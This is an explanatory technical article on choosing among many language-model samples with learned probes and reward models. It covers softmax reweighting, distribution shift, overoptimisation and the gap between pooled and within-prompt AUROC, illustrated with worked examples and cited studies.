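# Choosing among many language-model samples with a learned probe: how distribution shift causes failure, and how to detect and correct it

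## What does it mean to pick among many samples with a learned probe?

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Software usually draws the answer at random from those probabilities, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the same prompt can produce a different answer on each run. On a programming problem, some answers may pass every test while others fail. Best-of-N sampling uses this variation. The language model, here called the generator, produces N candidate answers to one prompt, a scoring function gives each candidate a number, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. Extra candidates bring diminishing returns, as *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes, so choosing N means weighing a higher expected score against the extra computation.

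The ideal scoring function would be the true reward, meaning the quality the user wants, such as whether a program passes all its tests. In deployment, the tests or answer key are often missing, or checking against them takes a lot of time or compute, so developers train a substitute. This can be a reward model, which is usually a whole language model trained further to output scores, or a probe, which is far smaller.

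### Hidden states and linear probes

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state. In Code-LLaMA-7B, a code-writing model from Meta, this list contains 4,096 numbers. Hidden states carry information about whether an answer is right. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, averaged the hidden states of answers that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote to 3,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. From these averages, a linear classifier predicted correctness with about 80% accuracy at each layer. The same model answers a little under half of their MATH test questions correctly, so always guessing "incorrect" would score only slightly above 50%.

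A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results. To find the weights, a developer samples candidates for a set of training problems, runs the tests, labels each candidate 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and fits the weights to those labels. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, do this with logistic regression, which turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

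probability of correct = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. This training does not change the language model, and the tests are used only to produce the labels.

The reader model, which supplies the hidden states, is often the generator but can be a different model. For example, OpenAI's interface to gpt-3.5-turbo does not expose hidden states, so *Q-Probe* (Li, Jelassi and colleagues, 2024) used the open model CodeLlama-70b to read gpt-3.5-turbo's answers.

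### The Q-Probe procedure

Q-Probe is a general recipe for choosing a candidate with a linear probe. At the time of use it has four steps:

1. Draw N candidates from the generator for the prompt.
2. Compute a hidden state for each prompt together with its candidate. For Code-LLaMA-7B, Li and colleagues took it from the 26th layer.
3. Apply the linear probe to each hidden state to get a score, Q.
4. Divide every score by a temperature β (beta) and pick one candidate at random, with probability proportional to exp(Q/β).

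The fourth step is softmax reweighting. A small β puts most of the probability on the top-scoring candidate, and as β goes to 0 the procedure becomes best-of-N. A very large β makes all N candidates equally likely, which is the same as ordinary sampling from the generator.

Suppose that a generator writes three programs, A, B and C, and that the probe gives them scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. With β = 0.1 the exponents are 9, 7 and 2. The exponentials are about 8,103, 1,097 and 7, which add up to 9,207, so A has a probability of 8,103/9,207, or 0.88. Other temperatures give the following:

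| β | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Expected probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.432 | 0.354 | 0.214 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.880 | 0.119 | 0.001 | 0.88 |
| Approaching 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

Now suppose only B passes its tests. Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 raises the expected score from 0.68 to 0.88 but cuts the chance of returning a working program from 35% to 12%.

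### What the procedure optimises

Li and colleagues proved what happens to softmax reweighting when N grows without limit. Write p₀(a | x) for the probability that the generator gives answer a to prompt x. The probability that the whole procedure returns a then approaches

p₀(a | x) · exp(Q(x, a)/β) / E[exp(Q/β)]

where E is the average over the generator's answers. The proof rests on the law of large numbers. Among N draws, the share that equals a settles at p₀(a | x), and the average of exp(Q/β) over the draws settles at its expected value.

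This limiting distribution is also the one that maximises

expected Q − β · KL(new distribution ‖ generator)

The KL divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another. It is the average, under the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the original one, and it is zero when the distributions are identical. The procedure therefore maximizes the probe's score minus a penalty for moving away from what the generator would normally write, and β sets the strength of that penalty.

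This expression does not include the true reward. Q can be any function that returns a number, so the theorem would hold even for a probe with random weights. The theorem guarantees that the probe's score is optimised well, but whether the user benefits depends on how closely that score follows the true reward on the candidates it ranks.

The output distribution can also differ noticeably from this limit at practical values of N. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) uses an example with three possible answers, which the generator produces with probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and which score 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. With β = 0.2, the formula above gives the third answer a probability of 0.70 in the limit. But with N = 4, the third answer appears among the candidates only 18.5% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴), so no selection rule can return it more often than that.

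The same paper proves that the gap to the limit, measured as a KL divergence, shrinks in proportion to 1/N, with a constant that is large when β is small. For scores between 0 and 1 and N = 48, the bound guarantees a gap below 0.1 only if β is at least about 0.33. Li and colleagues used β = 0.1 in their main coding experiment, so the theorem is a more reliable guide there to the direction in which the procedure shifts the distribution than to the exact distribution it reaches.

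### What a probe can gain

That experiment used MBPP, a benchmark of short Python programming tasks with tests. Li and colleagues trained probes on 464 problems, with Code-LLaMA-7B as both generator and reader model, and tested them on 500 others. The pass rate for a single random sample was 0.29. With N = 48, the probe trained with the best of their three losses reached 0.46, averaged over ten training runs. A perfect selector, which returns a passing program whenever one exists among the 48, would reach 0.76. The probe therefore achieved 0.17 of the possible 0.47 gain over random choice, a little over a third.

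A single random sample is a weak baseline, however. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, also generates only one answer, and it reached 0.38. Choosing among 48 samples with the probe scored 0.08 higher than greedy decoding. The probe also did better than a reward model that Li and colleagues fine-tuned from the same generator with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The reward model reached 0.34 when it chose among 48 candidates.

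### SWIFT and the cost of full reward models

Q-Probe reduces each candidate to one hidden state. A later design by Guo and colleagues, SWIFT (Simple Weighted Intrinsic Feedback Technique), uses every token and every layer. For each token, SWIFT joins the hidden states from all layers into one long vector and applies two linear functions to it. One output is a reward for that token. The other passes through an S-shaped function to become a gate between 0 and 1, which sets how much the token counts. The candidate's score is the gated average:

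score = sum of (gate × reward) / sum of gates

A three-token answer might have rewards of 0.2, −0.5 and 1.4 and gates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Its score is 1.18/1.2, or 0.98, while a plain average of the rewards would be 0.37. The last token dominates the score because its gate is much larger than the others. In the examples that Guo and colleagues inspected, the tokens with very high or low values of gate times reward included numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "answer".

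SWIFT has about 270,000 parameters for Llama-3.1-8B, while the six published reward models that Guo and colleagues compared it with have 7 to 13 billion. On MATH, averaged over three generators and three values of N, SWIFT selected correct answers 57.5% of the time, compared with 52.9% for the best of the six. Part of this lead may come from the training data, because each SWIFT scorer was trained on its own generator's answers to the same kind of question. To check this, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned one of the six, Eurus-7B, on SWIFT's training data. Its average on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K rose from 84.8% to 88.4%, which closed much of the gap to SWIFT's 89.0%. On MATH, its average rose only from 51.0% to 51.1%, so the training data explained almost none of the difference there.

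Reward models, like probes, can compute a score with a linear layer on top of a hidden state, which is how *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes the standard explicit reward model. Reward models take more compute because developers train the underlying language model for the purpose and then run it over the full text of every candidate. A probe that uses the generator's own hidden states doesn't need that second pass. Li and colleagues trained their probes in a few seconds, while LoRA fine-tuning took several hours, and they estimated that using a separate reward model takes twice as much inference compute as generation alone.

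Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, tested a somewhat larger scorer, a two-layer network with about 2 million parameters that takes stored hidden states as input. It needed roughly five orders of magnitude fewer arithmetic operations per candidate than a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The two performed nearly equally on GSM8K, but the reward model did better on harder mathematics, especially the AIME competition problems. Both approaches still require generating all N candidates.

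### AUROC

The usual measure of a probe's quality is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, suppose two correct candidates score 0.9 and 0.4, and three incorrect ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The correct candidate scores higher in five of the six correct-incorrect pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

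AUROC depends on which pairs of candidates are compared. Pooled AUROC mixes candidates for all prompts together, while within-problem AUROC compares only candidates for the same prompt, as selection requires. The two can differ greatly. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.842 for a linear probe on programming tasks, against 0.657 for a baseline that used only prompt length. But the probe reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model has generated anything. It would therefore give all candidates for one prompt the same score, and its within-problem AUROC would be exactly 0.5.

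### Distribution shift and its three forms

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a probe and the data it scores in use. Each scored example consists of a prompt and a candidate, and either can differ from those in the training data.

**Prompt shift** is a change in the prompts or tasks. Campos and colleagues train probes on LiveCodeBench, a collection of algorithmic programming challenges, and test them on BigCodeBench, a collection of practical tasks that call software libraries. They also train probes on Python programs and test them on C++ or Java programs.

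**Response shift** changes the source of the candidates but keeps the prompts the same. In an example from reward models, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) kept the prompts from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, and had two versions of Llama-3-8B write new answers to them.

Shifts in the prompts and shifts in the responses can reduce accuracy by different amounts. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested a reward model that judges which of two English summaries is better. Its accuracy was 72.3% on the original data. It fell to 70.3% when they translated only the source texts into French, Spanish or German, and to 65.7% when they translated only the summaries. These results come from one reward model and one artificial change, so the drops may differ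 in size for probes.

**Selection shift** arises from the selection rule, even when the prompts and the generator match the training data exactly. Suppose a developer trains a probe on ten ordinary candidates per prompt, then uses it to return the best of 1,000. The returned candidate will typically score in about the top 0.1% of the generator's output, and the training set contains very few examples from that range. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* cites results that bound the KL divergence between the output of best-of-N and that of the generator at log(N) − (N − 1)/N. This bound is 0.64 for N = 4, 2.9 for N = 48 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. High scores also come partly from the probe's mistakes, and in some experiments the selected answers get worse as N grows.

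## Why do more samples make a probe's errors worse?

Each extra candidate may be correct, but it may also be a wrong answer that the probe scores unusually high. The result of best-of-N therefore depends on how often the probe is right about the few answers it rates best, even when the generator rarely writes them. This section gives a general bound on how much selection can magnify the probe's error and uses two small models to show when this lowers the quality of the returned answer.

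### How much can selection magnify the error?

Suppose the generator gives an answer with probability p. Best-of-N can return that answer only if it is among the N draws, which happens with probability at most N × p. So best-of-N returns any given answer with at most N times its original probability. Sriraman and Block (2026) use this bound to analyze best-of-N in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. The same bound holds for softmax reweighting, because it also returns one of the N draws.

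The probe's squared error on an answer is (score − true reward)². Averaging it over selected answers means weighting each answer by its chance of being the one returned. None of these weights is more than N times the original, so the average is at most N times the average over ordinary samples. Deployment can add a second factor. If an answer is up to C times as likely in deployment as in the probe's training distribution (in other words, if the density ratio is at most C), then

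mean squared error on selected candidates ≤ N × C × mean squared error on the training distribution

With a training error of 0.001, C = 5 and N = 100, the bound is 0.5. When the true reward is 0 or 1, a probe that scores every candidate 0.5 is useless for choosing among them, yet its squared error is 0.25, half the bound. At N = 200 the bound reaches 1, the largest squared error possible for scores between 0 and 1, so it is uninformative for any N of 200 or more.

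This bound is a worst case, and how close a real probe comes to it depends on where its mistakes are. Suppose almost all of the 0.001 error comes from wrong answers that score just above the correct ones and make up one answer in 1,000. With C = 5, the deployed generator writes such an answer one time in 200, and best-of-100 returns one with probability 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 0.39. The mean squared error on selected candidates is therefore also about 0.39, not far below the bound.

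Suppose instead that every score is off by about 0.03, which gives the same training error of 0.001. The error on selected candidates stays at 0.001 for any N and any C. The ranking is perfect, because correct answers score at least 0.97 and wrong ones at most 0.03. The average training error is therefore a poor guide to how well selection will work.

The factor of N applies only at the very top of the score range. In best-of-100, a candidate at the 99th percentile of scores is about 37 times as likely to be the output as under ordinary sampling, while one at the 95th percentile is only 0.6 times as likely. The probe's mistakes on candidates that score below the top few percent therefore hardly matter at this N.

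### A probe with weight on the wrong feature

The bound covers any scoring function, but for a linear probe, a simple model gives the actual gain or loss. We assume that the probe's score and the true reward are both weighted sums of the numbers in the hidden state, called features here, with learned weights w for the probe and weights w* for the true reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes reward models with the same linear form. We also assume that the features of one prompt's candidates follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix S, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.

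The probe's scores then have a standard deviation of √(w'Sw), where w' is w written as a row. On average, the best of N candidates scores m standard deviations above the mean, where m is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws: 1.54 for N = 10, 2.51 for N = 100 and 3.24 for N = 1,000. The true reward follows the score only as far as the two vary together, and their covariance is w*'Sw. This gives

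expected gain in true reward = (w*'Sw / √(w'Sw)) × m

Only m depends on N. The fraction in front of it determines whether selection helps or harms, and a larger N increases that benefit or harm.

Suppose the true reward equals the first of two features, so w* = (1, 0), but the probe has learned w = (1, 0.5). In the training data, the irrelevant second feature has a variance of only 0.01, compared with 1 for the first. The wrong weight therefore adds just 0.5² × 0.01 = 0.0025 to the mean squared error, and removing it would barely reduce the training loss. If the second feature's variance rises to 25 in deployment, the same weight adds 0.5² × 25 = 6.25, which is 2,500 times as much.

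| Candidates | Factor | Gain at N = 10 | Gain at N = 100 | Gain at N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training (variances 1 and 0.01) | 1.00 | 1.54 | 2.50 | 3.24 |
| Second feature varies more (variances 1 and 25) | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 1.20 |
| The same, with a covariance of −3 | −0.24 | −0.37 | −0.61 | −0.79 |

In the last row, candidates with a high second feature tend to have a low first feature. This could happen if the second feature tracked answer length and the new generator's long answers were usually its worst. The probe then scores bad answers higher than good ones, so the selected answer gets worse as N grows.

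In the last row, best-of-100 raises the probe's score by 5.17 while the true reward falls by 0.61, so a developer who watched only the probe's scores would not notice the decline. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of gap to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid is typically an overestimate of the item's value.

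The earlier bound doesn't help with this example. Values of the second feature that are ordinary in deployment are so rare in training that the density ratio has no upper limit, so C is infinite.

### Why success can rise and then fall

In the linear model, selection either helps at every N or harms at every N. Many measured curves rise first and fall later, and a model with three groups of candidates is enough to produce that shape. Suppose that 30% of the candidates for a problem are correct. A small fraction e are wrong but score higher than all the correct ones. The remaining 0.7 − e are wrong and score lowest. Best-of-N succeeds when the draws include no overrated candidate and at least one correct one:

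probability of success = (1 − e)^N − (0.7 − e)^N

The first term is the chance of avoiding every overrated candidate. The second removes the cases in which all N draws come from the lowest group.

| e | Success at N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | Best N | Success at best N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 16 | 0.98 |
| 0.005 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 12 | 0.93 |
| 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 10 | 0.88 |

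At small N, the main risk is drawing no correct answer, and each new candidate reduces it. By N = 16 that risk is almost gone, and further candidates mostly add chances to draw an overrated answer. If a new generator writes overrated answers more often, the best N is smaller. For example, raising e, the chance that a candidate is overrated, from 0.001 to 0.005, which a density ratio of 5 allows, moves the best N only from 16 to 12 but cuts success at N = 100 from 0.90 to 0.61. Measured curves for different generators are in the section "What happens when the candidates come from a different model?"

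With e = 0.01, best-of-1,000 fails almost every time, but the usual test score would not reveal this. A correct candidate still outscores an incorrect one in 69 of every 70 comparisons, so the within-problem AUROC is 0.986.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives an exact formula for the success rate that includes this model as a special case. The formula divides scores into any number of bins, multiplies the chance that the top candidate falls in each bin by the share of correct answers there, and adds the results. As N grows, the success rate approaches the share of correct answers in the highest bin the generator can reach. In the three-group model, this share is zero. If half of the top group were correct, the success rate would approach 0.5.

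The same mistakes do less damage when the scorer only accepts or rejects candidates. Suppose a test suite accepts all the correct candidates and the fraction e = 0.01 of wrong ones, and the software returns an accepted candidate at random. By another of Iyengar's formulas, success then rises with N and levels off at 0.30/0.31, or 0.97. It doesn't fall because the overrated candidates only tie with the correct ones. A probe's finer scores help if its top-scoring answers are its most reliable, but otherwise they do harm.

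In Iyengar's data, the same scoring method did better than language-model judges on one benchmark and worse on another. The method was Weaver, which combines several weak verifiers into one score, and the candidates came from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, returning the top-scoring candidate gave 86–93% success, compared with about 81% for selection by language-model judges. On GPQA, a set of science questions, returning the top-scoring candidate gave only about 43%, compared with 46–49% for a single judge call.

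The three-group model also treats all problems as equally hard, which makes its predicted success rate rise too fast as attempts are added. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If that rate applied to every problem, ten attempts would include a correct answer 96% of the time. The measured per-problem rates give 61%, because Llama almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

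Khalaf and colleagues list four possible shapes for the curve of true reward against N: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and steady decline. They present a theorem that the curve has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward. The theorem holds if the true reward changes direction at most once as the score rises, but not for every bounded true reward. Suppose that the top 0.01% of candidates by score are correct, the next 1% are wrong, the next 30% are correct and the rest are wrong. Iyengar's formula then gives a success rate of 0.88 at N = 10, 0.10 at N = 1,000 and 0.99 at N = 50,000, so the curve turns twice.

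### From trained verifiers to overoptimisation

Iyengar cites Cobbe and colleagues (2021) as an early source for sampling many solutions and keeping one, and for outcome reward models, which score a finished solution. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied the harm that such selection can cause. Measuring this harm requires a true reward for thousands of answers, which is hard to get from human ratings. According to Khalaf and colleagues, the study therefore used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of the true reward. Researchers train other reward models, called proxies, on the gold model's preferences, then optimise a proxy and track the gold score.

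According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), the central finding of Gao and colleagues was that optimising the scores of small reward models eventually lowers the true reward. Gao and colleagues called this overoptimisation. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a rise followed by a fall as a common trend in best-of-N sampling, and proposes a remedy covered under "How can the selection rule limit the damage?"

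Later experiments show the same pattern. Khalaf and colleagues used the gold-and-proxy design with a 1.4-billion-parameter generator, 44-million-parameter proxies and 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. They trained the proxies on between 10,000 and 80,000 preference pairs, in some runs with 25% of the labels wrong. With some proxies, the gold score peaked and then declined. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) saw accuracy on GSM8K rise and then fall as N increased. These scorers were all reward models, not probes, but the selection step is the same.

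In another experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and built artificial scores that equalled the true reward except in the top few percent, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. As N increased, the expected true reward of best-of-N rose and then fell. When the scores were wrong only in the top 5%, softmax reweighting with a well-chosen temperature gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-N from around N = 50 upwards. The experiment shows that errors among the highest scores are enough to cause a fall, but not how common such errors are, because the researchers introduced them deliberately.

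Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, had human experts check mathematics answers that had passed an automatic verifier. The researchers grouped the answers by how many attempts the model needed to produce both a pass and a failure on the problem. The experts judged 28% of the answers to be false positives when two attempts were enough, 35% at three to four attempts and 49% at five to eight. Language models used as judges flagged far fewer. With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, the figures were 6.7%, 9.5% and 12.6%.

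Part of this increase comes from problem difficulty. If a verifier passes every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, and half of all answers are correct, about 5% of the passing answers are wrong. If only 5% of all answers are correct, about 49% of the passing answers are wrong. Problems that need more attempts are usually harder, so false positives would increase even if the verifier treated every wrong answer alike. Rao and colleagues' figures show that a larger sampling budget brings in less trustworthy answers across a set of problems, but not that quality falls with N on any one problem.

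### Heavy-tailed errors

Whether selection eventually fails also depends on how often the scorer makes very large mistakes. Kwa and colleagues model the score as the true reward plus an error, and study how the true reward changes as the minimum score for keeping an answer rises. Increasing N in best-of-N has a similar effect to raising that minimum.

An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. Kwa and colleagues prove two results for errors that are independent of the true reward. As the threshold rises, the expected true reward above it falls back to the generator's ordinary average if the error has a heavy enough tail and the true reward has a sufficiently lighter one. It instead grows without limit if the error has a sufficiently light tail and the true reward has no upper limit.

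The distribution of errors also matters when the reward is pass-or-fail, and so has an upper limit. Suppose 30% of candidates are correct, with a true reward of 1, and the rest have a true reward of 0. A correct candidate scores above a threshold t if its error exceeds t − 1, while a wrong one needs an error above t. If errors are normally distributed, wrong candidates become far rarer than correct ones above the threshold as t rises, so nearly all candidates above a high threshold are correct. If errors are instead heavy-tailed, exceeding x with probability 1/x³ for x of at least 1, then a correct candidate scores above t = 100 with probability 1/99³ and a wrong one with probability 1/100³, so a correct candidate has hardly any advantage.

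| Share of candidates above the threshold | Correct among them, normal errors with standard deviation 1 | Correct among them, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 75% | 59% |
| 0.1% | 93% | 37% |
| One in a million | 99% | 31% |

Passing the probe's sum through a logistic function doesn't remove the problem, because the function keeps the scores in the same order, so best-of-N picks the same candidates.

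To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models (one built on Pythia 1.4B, and Starling 7B-alpha) but no probes. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, although Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. A separate search for token sequences that Starling would score very highly found only modest scores. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed but don't prove it, because the researchers measured total scores and not the errors.

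If reward models' errors are light-tailed, the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues found needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent. In their example, the answers' true quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The scorer adds a normal error with variance 4 when quality is between −1 and 1, and is exact otherwise. The errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality.

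Even so, the highest scores come almost entirely from the middling answers, because an error of several points is much more common than an answer several points better than average. The expected quality of the selected answers therefore stops rising. Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, but the correct limit appears to be 1, because the best of the middling answers need the smallest error to reach a given score. Either limit supports their conclusion that selection can fail to pick the best answers even when the scorer is unbiased and its errors are light-tailed. They also leave open the possibility that the reward models Gao and colleagues used had heavy-tailed errors after all.

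### Is best-of-N the wrong rule?

If large N is dangerous, a developer could tune N or replace best-of-N. Two theoretical papers disagree about whether tuning is enough, and much of the disagreement comes from their different measures of error and success.

Huang and colleagues measure a scorer by its mean squared error on the generator's ordinary answers. They measure a selection method's loss by how much lower its expected true reward is than that of some better method of answering. The loss also depends on coverage, which is the ratio of the better method's probability for an answer to the generator's, averaged over the better method's answers. This ratio is larger when the generator writes those answers less often. Their upper bound on the loss of best-of-N has two main terms. One is proportional to coverage divided by N and shrinks as N grows, while the other is √(N × mean squared error)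 and increases.

The best N balances the two terms. At that N, the guaranteed loss is proportional to the cube root of the mean squared error, if coverage is fixed and logarithmic factors are ignored. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which best-of-N can do no better than this at any N. They also derive a lower limit on the loss for all selection methods, which a more elaborate algorithm in the same paper reaches. This limit is proportional to the square root of the mean squared error, which is smaller than the cube root when errors are small. Reducing the mean squared error 1,000-fold would therefore reduce the guaranteed loss about 32-fold for that algorithm, but only 10-fold for best-of-N with the best N.

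Sriraman and Block object to both measures. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not the candidate that best-of-N picks. Developers also often train reward models on comparisons between two answers, which contain no numerical rewards. Sriraman and Block instead measure how often the scorer ranks two random answers differently from the true reward, and judge a method by its win rate, the chance that its answer beats a random one from the generator. They prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal on these measures, up to a logarithmic factor.

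Expected reward and win rate can diverge when a rare answer is extremely valuable. Suppose one answer is worth 100 and all the others are worth between 0 and 1. Missing the valuable answer greatly lowers the expected reward but hardly affects the win rate, because another answer from the top 1% already beats about 99% of the generator's output. The hard cases in Huang and colleagues' proof rely on rare answers of this kind, so they don't carry over to win rate.

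The dispute mostly disappears for code and mathematics problems with a simple right-or-wrong result, because expected reward and win rate then measure the same thing up to a constant factor. Huang and colleagues also prove a stronger guarantee for best-of-N when the probability ratio behind coverage has a modest maximum as well as a modest average. If 30% of the generator's answers are correct, a method that draws only from those answers multiplies each one's probability by 1/0.3, or about 3.3. The average and maximum ratios are then both about 3.3, and tuned best-of-N comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible loss.

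Neither paper shows that a large N is safe. In Sriraman and Block's bound, the term for the scorer's mistakes grows in proportion to N, and they also propose a modified rule to stop over-selection. N is also hard to tune because the best value can differ from prompt to prompt. In the three-group model with e = 0.001, the best N is 16 when 30% of the candidates are correct and 239 when only 1% are. Huang and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to know where the decline begins.

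## Why can a probe with a high test score still rank one prompt's candidates badly?

Pooled AUROC mixes candidates from many prompts, so a probe can score well by recognising which prompts are easy. That does not help it choose among answers to the same prompt. This mismatch between the metric and the probe's use exists at every N, even when the generator and tasks are the same in training and deployment.

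### An example with two prompts

Suppose a test set has two prompts with ten candidates each. On the easy prompt nine of the ten candidates are correct, and on the hard prompt only one is. The probe gives every candidate for the easy prompt a score of 0.9 and every candidate for the hard prompt a score of 0.1. The set contains ten correct and ten incorrect candidates, which make 100 pairs:

| Correct candidate | Incorrect candidate | Pairs | Credit towards AUROC |
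|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt | Hard prompt | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| Easy prompt | Easy prompt | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5 (ties) |
| Hard prompt | Hard prompt | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.5 (ties) |
| Hard prompt | Easy prompt | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |

The credits add up to 90, so the pooled AUROC is 0.90. The within-problem AUROC is 0.50, because every pair from the same prompt is a tie. Best-of-10 with this probe therefore picks at random and succeeds 90% of the time on the easy prompt and 10% on the hard one, whereas a perfect selector would always succeed on both.

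Checking the probe's calibration would not expose the problem either, because the scores are perfectly calibrated. Of the candidates that score 0.9, 90% are correct, and of those that score 0.1, 10% are.

### Most test pairs mix two prompts

Pooled AUROC is a weighted average of two parts:

pooled AUROC = s × AUROC on same-prompt pairs + (1 − s) × AUROC on different-prompt pairs

Here s is the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which both candidates answer the same prompt. In the example s is 0.18, and it shrinks quickly as the test set grows. With 100 prompts, each with equal numbers of correct and incorrect candidates, s is 0.01.

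*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) applies this formula to scores that measure a model's certainty about the tokens it writes. These are not trained probes, but the arithmetic is the same. On average, 99.05% of the correct-incorrect pairs came from different questions. One score, logit gap, had an AUROC of 0.583 on same-question pairs, 0.801 on different-question pairs, and 0.799 on all pairs pooled. If s is 0.0095, raising a scorer's same-question AUROC from 0.5 to 1 would raise its pooled AUROC by less than 0.005.

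Some test sets contain only one answer per problem, so s is zero and the pooled AUROC includes no comparisons between answers to the same problem, which are the ones selection requires. For such data, *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) recommends measuring how much a score adds to a baseline that uses only the question. With many answers per problem, researchers can compute the within-problem AUROC directly.

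A baseline that uses only task difficulty can be hard to beat on pooled AUROC, even though it can't rank runs of the same task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) studies predictors of whether an AI agent will fail at a task it carries out over many steps. An artificial predictor given only each task's difficulty reached a pooled AUROC of 0.945 in one setting and exactly 0.5 within a task. Predictors that also used information from the run reached 0.732 to 0.752 pooled, but only 0.498 to 0.542 within a task. Their pooled scores make them look moderately useful, but they were close to chance at choosing between two runs of the same task.

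### A well-calibrated probe that only ties with voting

The clearest example for probes comes from question answering. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained logistic-regression probes on two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B-Reasoning. These models write out a chain of thought before answering, and the probe reads the hidden state at the last token before the final answer. The training questions came from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge dataset. The tests used 1,000 new TriviaQA questions and 1,000 from each of three other factual benchmarks, with ten sampled answers per question.

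As a measure of confidence, the probe worked well. On TriviaQA with Qwen3-14B, its expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual share of correct answers, was 0.015. The confidence that the model stated in its own text had an error of 0.178. The probe's AUROC was much lower, however, when Xi and colleagues compared only answers to the same question:

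| Dataset | Qwen3-14B, pooled | Qwen3-14B, within-question | Ministral-3-8B, pooled | Ministral-3-8B, within-question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.948 | 0.743 | 0.919 | 0.723 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.913 | 0.700 | 0.902 | 0.672 |
| NQ-open | 0.826 | 0.587 | 0.816 | 0.587 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 0.705 | 0.561 | 0.628 | 0.555 |
| All four | not given | 0.650 | not given | 0.637 |

On three of these datasets, the probe was also tested on questions from a source it had not been trained on. TriviaQA did not involve this shift, but the within-question figure there was still about 0.2 below the pooled one.

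Xi and colleagues then drew 32 answers per question and compared returning the one with the highest probe score with majority voting, which returns the most common answer and needs no hidden states. The probe beat voting in three of the eight combinations of model and dataset and lost in the other five. Averaged over all eight, the probe was right 38.1% of the time and voting 38.7%. A perfect selector would have reached 54.6%. In the ten-answer test, a single random answer was right about 35% of the time.

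Drawing more samples did not bring the probe closer to the perfect selector. On TriviaQA with Qwen3-14B, the probe's accuracy stayed at 77.8% when the number of samples rose from 16 to 32, while the perfect selector's accuracy rose from 86.0% to 87.9%. Reading a different layer would not have helped much either, since the probe's accuracy on TriviaQA stayed between 74.8% and 77.8% across all 40 layers.

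The probe's tie with voting is less surprising given that an answer's frequency among the ten samples ranked the answers to a single question about as well as the probe did. Frequency had a within-question AUROC of 0.637 for Qwen3-14B and 0.669 for Ministral-3-8B. Selection could also help on only about a quarter of the questions, because on the rest the ten samples were either all correct or all incorrect.

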